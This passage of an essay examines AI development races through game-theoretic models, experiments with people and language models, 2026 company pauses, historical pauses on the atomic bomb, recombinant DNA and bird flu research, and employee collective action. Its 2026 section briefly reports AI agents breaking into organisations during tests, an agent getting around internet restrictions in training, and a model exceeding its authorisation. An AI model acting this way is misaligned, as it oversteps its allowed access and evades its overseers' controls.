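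If the danger from models in use is 0.5 percentage points a month, it adds up to about nine points over 18 months. Taking 36 months instead would double it to 18 points at the same monthly rate. Extra safety research would have to cut that rate by at least half to keep the total from rising above nine. The danger from training depends on how much capability the laboratory gains, not on how long it takes, so extra knowledge can only reduce it. The argument for going slowly is therefore stronger if most of the danger comes from training new models. It is weaker for a laboratory that slows down alone, since its rivals' models will still be in use.

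### People in a simulated race

All these models assume that people calculate what is best for them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired up volunteers from an online platform, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

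Each Unsafe choice also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the winner had earned. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was proportionally lower for players who chose Unsafe less often, and losers never suffered a setback.

Even at the 90% risk level, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe in a single round, she would win outright, with a 10% risk of a setback. She could expect about 99 points, while her rival would get 8.6. But if both chose Unsafe in every round, each could expect only 6.8.

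Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. One of the paper's captions states the reverse, but the test statistics and regressions both show that the 10% group chose it more often.

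The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was what the other player had just chosen. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were a little over twice as high after the opponent had chosen it. The link was weaker in the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair to have its own general tendency, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers had not planned to study this pattern, and they warn that the figures do not prove one player's choice caused the other's.

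There is less evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was significant when the analysis included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) but not when it didn't (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate pointed the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

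A setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so choosing Unsafe was a gamble that wronged no one else. Every player also had a rival, and without a comparison group of people developing the technology alone, the experiment could not measure how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. It does suggest that people who are not especially fond of risk may take a good deal of it when they see a rival do the same.

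### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano was the most cautious model, choosing it 17% of the time, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Individual people differed widely from one another, while most of the models kept to a narrow range.

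The human players' attitudes to risk had not predicted their choices, but describing a company's boss as cautious or daring strongly affected GPT-5-nano's. In races with three to five players, when the model was in the lead, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time under a cautious boss and 63% under a daring one. This is weak evidence of how a real executive's character matters, because the description was close to an instruction on how to play.

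It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. The models behaved very differently under the same rules, but this doesn't show that any of them weighed the danger and chose to accept it.

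### Markets and conscience

*Morals and Markets* (2013), by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, tested whether competition makes people more willing to harm others, which neither version of the race did. Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, a seller and a buyer, over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Among the sellers, 72.2% were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower people's moral standards.

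Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the two groups also differed in repetition, since people who decided alone did so once while those in the market bargained ten times. The researchers ran a similar experiment in Zurich in which taking the money, up to 20 Swiss francs, cancelled a 60-franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. They varied whether people decided in a market separately from the number of rounds, and counted how many would cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

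| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Bargaining in a market** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one decision made alone with ten rounds of bargaining reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the market makes no detectable difference when the number of rounds is held constant, so the higher figures came from repetition.

This is partly because the ten-round figures use each person's lowest price in any round, so someone who was generous nine times and gave in once counts as having given in. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57%, with or without a market. On average, people did not become more selfish over the rounds. Many seem to have behaved well in some rounds and allowed themselves a lapse in others.

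Developers also face the same kind of decision repeatedly. If a laboratory has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure each time it considers a risky release, the chance that it gives in at least once in ten such decisions is about 65%. Even if the laboratory never becomes less scrupulous, one lapse could cause a disaster.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked 45 research teams to each design a test of whether competition affects moral conduct, because the result of a single experiment can easily depend on the details of its design. About 400 people took part in each test, and 18,123 took part in total. Around half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations or generosity to other participants.

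Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was −0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022) using each team's own analysis, and −0.086 (−0.144 to −0.027) when the organisers analysed every experiment in the same way. The true average is therefore probably negative but almost certainly small. An effect of −0.085 would reduce the share of a group that behaves well from 50% to about 47%.

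The results varied across designs much more than chance would explain. Using the standardised analysis, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs. If these effects are normally distributed, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten and harm it by more than 0.2 standard deviations in about a quarter. They found no clear negative effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated highest.

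These experiments used small sums and strangers, while people at an AI laboratory may compete for years with careers and fortunes at stake. Competition could make them less moral to a greater degree than the experiments found, but nobody has measured this. For now, there is a stronger case that competition changes what it is sensible to do than that it makes people less moral.

### Which companies survive

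Competition can also change which developers lead an industry, even if none of them changes their behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that advanced AI is easier and faster to build without regard for safety, so those who abandon precautions may build it first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. If developers differ this much, the first to succeed may not be typical in their attitude to safety.

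Suppose half of an industry consists of cautious companies that grow by 30% a year, and the other half of hasty ones that grow by 50%. After five years the hasty companies make up 67% of the industry, though none of them has become hastier. A survey of developers at the start would have been a misleading guide to who would build most of the technology five years later.

In the race experiment, too, winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points according to Pham and colleagues. The rules guaranteed a difference in this direction, because Unsafe choices moved players forward faster. But the rules also made winners face the consequences of their risks at the end of the race, and real companies may not face them so soon. If a reckless company has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, it has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and its careful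 rivals may have closed by then.

### When caution pays

Competition would favour careful companies if customers, courts or investors punished reckless ones quickly enough. A bank is unlikely to buy an AI system that leaks its clients' data. Careful companies may also find it easier to hire, as Amodei says Anthropic does.

Liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for harm done to others, can make it profitable to be careful. Suppose a company can earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model a month early, but this raises the chance of an accident costing other people $50 billion by one percentage point. The expected harm is $500 million. If the company would have to pay for all the damage, waiting is more profitable. But if it owns only $20 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected bill is $200 million and releasing early is still profitable. Liability therefore works well for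 ordinary accidents, badly for the largest ones, and not at all for a disaster that leaves no one alive to sue.

Some sceptics doubt that developers would race with no thought for safety. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports this argument and the objection that an AI race has no finish line. If capabilities just keep improving, a company that falls a month behind can catch up, so it has less reason to take a desperate risk. The survey's reply is that human-level AI could give whoever has it enormous power, and that slowing down brings little immediate benefit. Both sides would probably agree that the pressure to cut corners depends on how much a developer gains by being first.

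Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that two self-interested countries could each have good reason to stop developing superintelligence, even if the prize for winning is large. In earlier models, a catastrophe was often no worse than losing to a rival. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be far worse, and assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a country races.

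In a simplified version with two equally capable countries, winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe means a loss of *C* for both. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses is sure to finish first but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 2.3, and then neither country wants to break a joint pause. A government might well put *C* much higher if catastrophe means the end of the country.

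If the other country is already racing, pausing gives up any chance of winning without reducing the shared risk, so racing is better. Fear of catastrophe has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side will pause if it trusts the other to pause. In the full model, where it is uncertain who would win, pausing can be best whatever the other side does if the potential harm is great enough. A pause is also easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, and two countries are most likely to race when they are almost level.

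This model describes governments, and a company may have different incentives. Its shareholders can lose no more money than they invested, though they and their families would also face the catastrophe. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the calculation shows that even a completely selfish competitor does not necessarily gain by racing.

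Experts also seem to think that precautions would help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of the danger from 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance of competition leading to a catastrophe within five years at an average of 16.6% if organisations carried on as usual, and at 10% or less with practical safety measures in place. The definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, so these are not estimates of the chance of human extinction.

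### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

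The two-laboratory example helps explain why a well-meaning company might make this change. If it believes its rivals are less careful, it will expect that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous. But Anthropic's rule allows a pause only when the race is not close, so if every laboratory adopted it, none would pause in a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, the leader takes the fewest precautions when its lead is smallest.

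Later that year, companies did pause some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

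In September, OpenAI suspended other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the suspension to an agent that had got around restrictions on internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

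OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with limited access at first. Restraint does not seem to have put investors off immediately. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But OpenAI had yet to secure that money, and investors may have given more weight to its earlier growth than to the delay.

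These decisions show that a company can stop on its own despite competition, but they tell us less about why it stops. Executives worried about the public would have good reason to pause after such incidents, but so would executives worried about lawsuits, regulators and customers, since a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product. Anthropic's summer pause, which lasted a few weeks and covered certain kinds of training, was also much smaller than the halt to development it once promised, so it does not mean the company has gone back to its old policy. A company would give stronger evidence of good faith by holding back a model that worked well and that customers wanted, before anything had gone wrong and while a rival was about to overtake it.

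## What physicists and biologists did with earlier dangerous technologies

Scientists have sometimes held back work before anything went wrong. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. Thirty years earlier, physicists had kept building the atomic bomb even after Germany, the rival they feared, was no longer competing to build one. Both groups included conscientious people, so other differences between the two cases may help explain when good intentions can change an outcome.

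### Why physicists built the bomb

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons, while those at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago developed the reactors that made plutonium for them. In June 1945 seven of the Chicago staff, led by the German refugee physicist James Franck, sent the government a secret memorandum on the bomb's political consequences, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It stated that American scientists had started the work mainly because German scientists were working on a bomb and their government would have no scruples about using it.

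In November 1945, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had recently resigned as director of Los Alamos, gave a longer list of motives in a speech to its scientists, later published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). Besides fear of the enemy, he mentioned curiosity, a sense of adventure, and a belief that the world ought to know such weapons were possible. Some had also felt that the bomb was less likely to lead to disaster if the United States developed it than if anyone else did. Founders of AI laboratories now make a similar argument about their own companies.

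Oppenheimer thought these reasons were sincere but that the real one was simpler: "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing." He was speaking three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, to people who had helped build the bomb. It may have been comforting to think that they could not have done otherwise, but one of his former colleagues had stopped working on the bomb.

### Why nearly everyone stayed

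Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote forty years later, he recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

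Rotblat gave several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to campaign against its use only once the war was over. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He considered all these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

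This is one man's impression, and parts of his story are in doubt. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls his departure "far more complicated" than he described, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) describes him as the only scientist to walk out, but finds that his papers contradict some of what he wrote. Other evidence supports what he said about curiosity and absorption in the work. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, reports that the physicist Richard Feynman, who was also at Los Alamos, later admitted that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

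Not everyone knew as early as Rotblat that the German threat had gone. Franck and his colleagues wrote that they had worried about a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe, so their original reason for the work disappeared only in May 1945. But scientists did not resign in large numbers in the three months between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima either.

Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project could hardly have encouraged others to resign, because he couldn't tell them why he was leaving. Security officers accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of their evidence was invented, but they still forbade him to tell anyone his reasons, so he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

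Some of those who stayed did discuss the question. Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war, ran the group Rotblat had worked in. In early 1945 he called a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", as staff called the bomb, and about twenty people came. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, he said that Oppenheimer warned him against holding the meeting, then attended and dominated it. The group worried that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war, and that countries would then set up the United Nations without knowing it existed. They decided to finish the bomb so that someone could demonstrate it before the United Nations was set up.

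Wilson called this a rationalisation. The founding conference of the United Nations ran from April to June, but the bomb was not tested until 16 July. By then this reason for hurrying had lapsed as well, but the work went on. Rotblat quit once the rival he feared had stopped, while many of his colleagues continued because they had found new reasons or no longer looked for any.

The people in charge had never made the project depend on Germany. As early as May 1943 a military committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 a senior official asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. According to Byers, Groves replied that holding back would damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that they would still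 need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

### The appeals from Chicago

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in Chicago, had done as much as anyone to start the atomic bomb project. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up work on atomic weapons. In the spring of 1945 he wanted to warn Roosevelt of a future arms race, and Einstein wrote to ask the president to meet him. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took his warning to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians easier to manage.

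Szilard was also a member of Franck's committee, which proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. The committee argued mostly on strategic grounds. If an international agreement to control atomic weapons was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it needed. If no agreement was possible, the United States should delay even a demonstration, because rivals would start racing as soon as they knew the bomb worked. The committee thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

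The committee believed that every great power would want an agreement and that only distrust stood in the way, which makes the situation an assurance game. Since no country could risk its survival on another country's promise, the committee suggested that inspectors ration uranium ore or track every pound of it.

The memorandum came too late. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had set up an Interim Committee to advise the president on atomic energy. On 1 June, ten days before the memorandum's date, the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers reports that historians think President Truman made his decision later that day, after meeting Byrnes. Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the memorandum to Stimson with a covering note that, in Byers's view, misdescribed its contents and seemed meant to weaken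 its effect.

Stimson asked the Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, including Compton and Oppenheimer, for their opinion. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy.

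The four advisers also said they wanted better international relations and fewer deaths. They favoured telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. They cared more about preventing war than about abolishing one kind of bomb, and they thought immediate use might help. Both groups admitted they had no special authority in politics, but Franck's committee thought its knowledge of the danger obliged it to speak, while the advisers deferred to the government. Both groups wanted peace, and much of their disagreement was about what would happen and what scientists were entitled to say.

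It is also uncertain whether a demonstration would have worked. In *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out that Franck's committee wanted a demonstration to impress the allies and prepare the way for arms control, while the advisers asked whether it would make Japan surrender. An explosion over Tokyo Bay at night would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds and left no lasting evidence. Bombing a forest near Tokyo would have flattened trees over an area three kilometres wide, and they think it might have impressed the Japanese government as much as the destruction of two distant cities. But they doubt that any demonstration would have persuaded Stalin to give up an arms race.

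In July, Compton asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
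| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People could read these results in opposite ways. The first three options all allowed full use in the end, and together they won 87% of the vote. *Unexpected Opposition*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, says this was presented as 87% support for some kind of military use. But three of the options put a demonstration first, and they won 83%. The most popular option was also ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could have meant bombing an army base or an empty field. Still, few of the scientists polled wanted immediate, unrestricted use, and even fewer ruled out using the bomb altogether.

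Szilard meanwhile circulated a petition asking the president not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He then softened it to win more support. The final text, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. It had 70 signatures, including Szilard's own.

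Truman never saw Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how Groves insisted that it go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it through Groves's deputy to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret while Stimson and Truman were still in Europe. At Oak Ridge, a project site in Tennessee, the army stopped people collecting signatures. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Many project workers could not have signed anyway, because the army had not told them they were building a bomb.

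Two lists in the project's files, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, sort the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates they left the project. Officials may have used the lists to retaliate against the signers, an inference drawn in the notes to the online edition of the petition.

A few officials controlled the decision to use the bomb, and by July 1945 they no longer needed the objectors' help. The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its work, so its staff had time to think about the consequences but little power to delay anything. Los Alamos still had bombs to assemble, and its leading scientists might have held up the project by refusing to work. But they were racing to finish, and few of them objected. This contrast suggests deadlines influence whether people raise moral questions. The evidence is limited, because Szilard and Franck happened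 to be in Chicago and might have organised opposition anywhere.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put it into bacteria, which then copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned him in 1971 that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

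In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider drawing up guidelines, and they called for an international meeting.

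About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists continued to rule out a few experiments. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

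Several things made it easy to comply. Few laboratories could do these experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The NIH paid for much of the American work and could withdraw its grants. The letter listed particular experiments, so biologists knew what to stop and could carry on with the rest of their research. Complying delayed those experiments by some months, but nobody fell behind because their competitors were waiting too.

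Biologists could also detect most cheating without inspectors. University scientists build their reputations by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed whoever did it. This check works only where people want credit for their results. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme in the same years, and the pause gave it no reason to stop. The programme later used genetic engineering.

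Commercial stakes were modest during the pause. Genentech, the first major company built on the new methods, was founded in April 1976, after the pause had ended. The rules soon came under more strain. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified while it was competing to clone the gene for insulin, a valuable drug. It destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. If Berg had written his letter five years later, more people would have had money to lose by agreeing to it.

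Critics objected that the scientists had decided which questions to consider as well as how to answer them. The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the consequences of their work but complained that they alone had decided to impose and lift the pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents examined the subject.

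Other critics thought the pause was unnecessary. The feared epidemics did not happen, later research suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had thought, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. The biologists could not have known in 1974 how the research would turn out, so their caution may still have been reasonable. Asilomar is evidence that scientists can keep to a pause, but not that this one prevented a disaster.

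### The bird flu pause

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The teams wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Opponents feared that the viruses might escape, or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon.

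In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments. It lasted about a year. During the pause, an American advisory board that had first wanted the journals to leave out important details dropped its objection to revised versions of the two papers, and both appeared in full. In January 2013, the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had decided how to regulate the work.

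The flu researchers were also a small group, dependent on public funders and keen to publish. But they thought their research would protect people from a pandemic, so a long pause seemed dangerous to them as well as inconvenient. The crucial experiments were already complete, and nobody could take back the results once they were published. Asilomar's main biological precaution, using weakened organisms, was also of limited use. Berg could work with a weakened bacterium because he was interested in the DNA inside it, whereas the flu researchers were studying the property that made their virus dangerous.

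The United States government later imposed a longer pause. After accidents at American laboratories in 2014, it stopped funding new work likely to make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous to people. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process. The pause held up such research for three years where it depended on government funding, but did not bind scientists with other sources of money.

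### Comparing the conditions

| | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | H5N1 flu, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | One main government programme | A small number of laboratories | A few dozen research groups at most |
| **Who decided** | The president and a few advisers | Scientists, then their funder | Scientists, then funders and governments |
| **Rivalry** | War, and expected competition with the Soviet Union | Mainly for scientific credit | Mainly for scientific credit |
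| **Could others check compliance?** | No, because the work was secret | Mostly, through grants and publications | Mostly, through grants and publications |
| **Result** | Officials rejected or ignored the appeals | The pause held until new precautions were ready | The pause held for a year, but the disputed results still came out |

Having few actors was not enough to stop dangerous work, since the atomic bomb case had the fewest. Unlike the physicists, the biologists controlled the work they wanted to stop. They also faced weaker rivals and could tell if someone broke the agreement.

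Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because several changed at once. The cases are also a poor sample because they are famous, and a field that quietly dropped a dangerous project may have left little for historians to study. They are not independent either. Pollack compared biology in the early 1970s to physics before Hiroshima, so the physicists' failure may have helped make the biologists careful.

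AI in 2026 involves rivalry, as atomic weapons did. Companies compete for enormous sums, and governments fear that other countries will get ahead, as American officials feared about the Soviet Union. Most AI developers also have little say over what their employers release, but they can speak and resign much more freely than physicists could under wartime secrecy. Several people who signed the July statement on pacing AI run companies or research departments. They have real influence over the work they have warned about, which puts them closer to Oppenheimer's position than to Szilard's.

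As with recombinant DNA, relatively few organisations can do the most advanced AI work, and some of the people doing it raised the alarm. The other conditions that helped the biologists are mostly missing. Frontier laboratories have no common funder that could cut them off, and a company can profit from a model without publishing how it made it. It is also hard to say in advance which training runs are dangerous, whereas Berg's letter named two kinds of experiment. But training a large model requires many specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to count, much as Franck's committee wanted to count uranium.

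The flu case is closer to what AI companies did this summer. OpenAI and Anthropic paused particular kinds of work for weeks at a time after incidents, and decided for themselves when to start again. They also face the same problem with precautions as the flu researchers, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it useful. A model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and the people who repair those flaws.

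AI staff have one advantage over the Chicago scientists, which is that their employers still need them. If many leading researchers threatened to stop work, they would put far more pressure on a laboratory than Szilard's petition put on the army. That advantage may not last, because if AI systems take over much of AI research, as the July signatories think may happen soon, a laboratory will lose less when its researchers refuse to work.

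## How developers have acted together to change outcomes

An employer can replace one researcher who refuses to work, but not most of its researchers at once. In the earlier example of 100 able candidates for 20 posts, half the posts stay empty if 90 candidates agree to refuse. Each of the 90 can refuse without believing that her refusal alone would change the outcome, as long as she trusts the others to refuse too.

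That trust can be enough to change a decision. In the earlier assurance game, two laboratories value the outcome at 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race and 0 if only one slows down. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better once *p* is above one third. A public statement that raised A's estimate from 20% to 40% would lead A to slow down without changing its values. The same statement would not change A's decision in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better for A whatever B does.

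### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter extended this reasoning to crowds in a 1978 article on riots, strikes and other collective behaviour. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she joins in. Suppose ten researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 for refusing to work on a project. The first refuses on principle, the second refuses because one colleague has, and each of the others follows in turn until all ten have refused.

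If the researcher with a threshold of 3 had left the company last month, three people would still refuse, but the next person would need to see four refusals, so nobody else would join. Managers would see three troublemakers and six loyal employees, although all nine would hold the same views as before their colleague left.

Making refusal slightly less risky can cause it to start spreading again. If a new law against retaliation lowers everyone's threshold by one, the researcher who needed four others to refuse first now needs three, and all nine refuse. Dismissing a few outspoken people can have the opposite effect by raising the thresholds of those who remain.

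Some groups fail to act only because nobody wants to go first. If ten researchers would each refuse to work on a project provided that five others did, all ten may keep working on it indefinitely. They could solve this with a pledge that takes effect once six people have signed. An open letter is a looser version of such a pledge, and it helps most where people underestimate how many colleagues agree with them, as the computer science students did.

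### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

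The signatories made up less than 5% of the workforce. They probably succeeded because the contract was small, reportedly worth $9 million at first, though managers hoped for much more, and because AI researchers were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere. The project continued with other contractors, including Palantir, much as one would expect from the replaceability argument.

In February 2025, Google dropped the promise about weapons that its staff had won in 2018. The promise was a company policy, so managers could change it whenever they liked. Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then the company had also become more willing to punish protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government.

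### The return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had warned in a signed letter that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and he was still running the company three years later.

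No company could replace nine tenths of its staff in a week, and Microsoft's offer meant employees risked very little by signing. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, refusing may have taken more courage than signing. Money mattered too, because employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

This was the most powerful collective action by AI developers so far, but it did not push for caution. The board's duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, and its power to dismiss the chief executive was one of the few checks on a frontier laboratory. The staff may have sincerely believed that removing Altman would damage that mission, particularly since the directors explained so little. But the outcome may discourage future boards from using that power.

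### The right to warn

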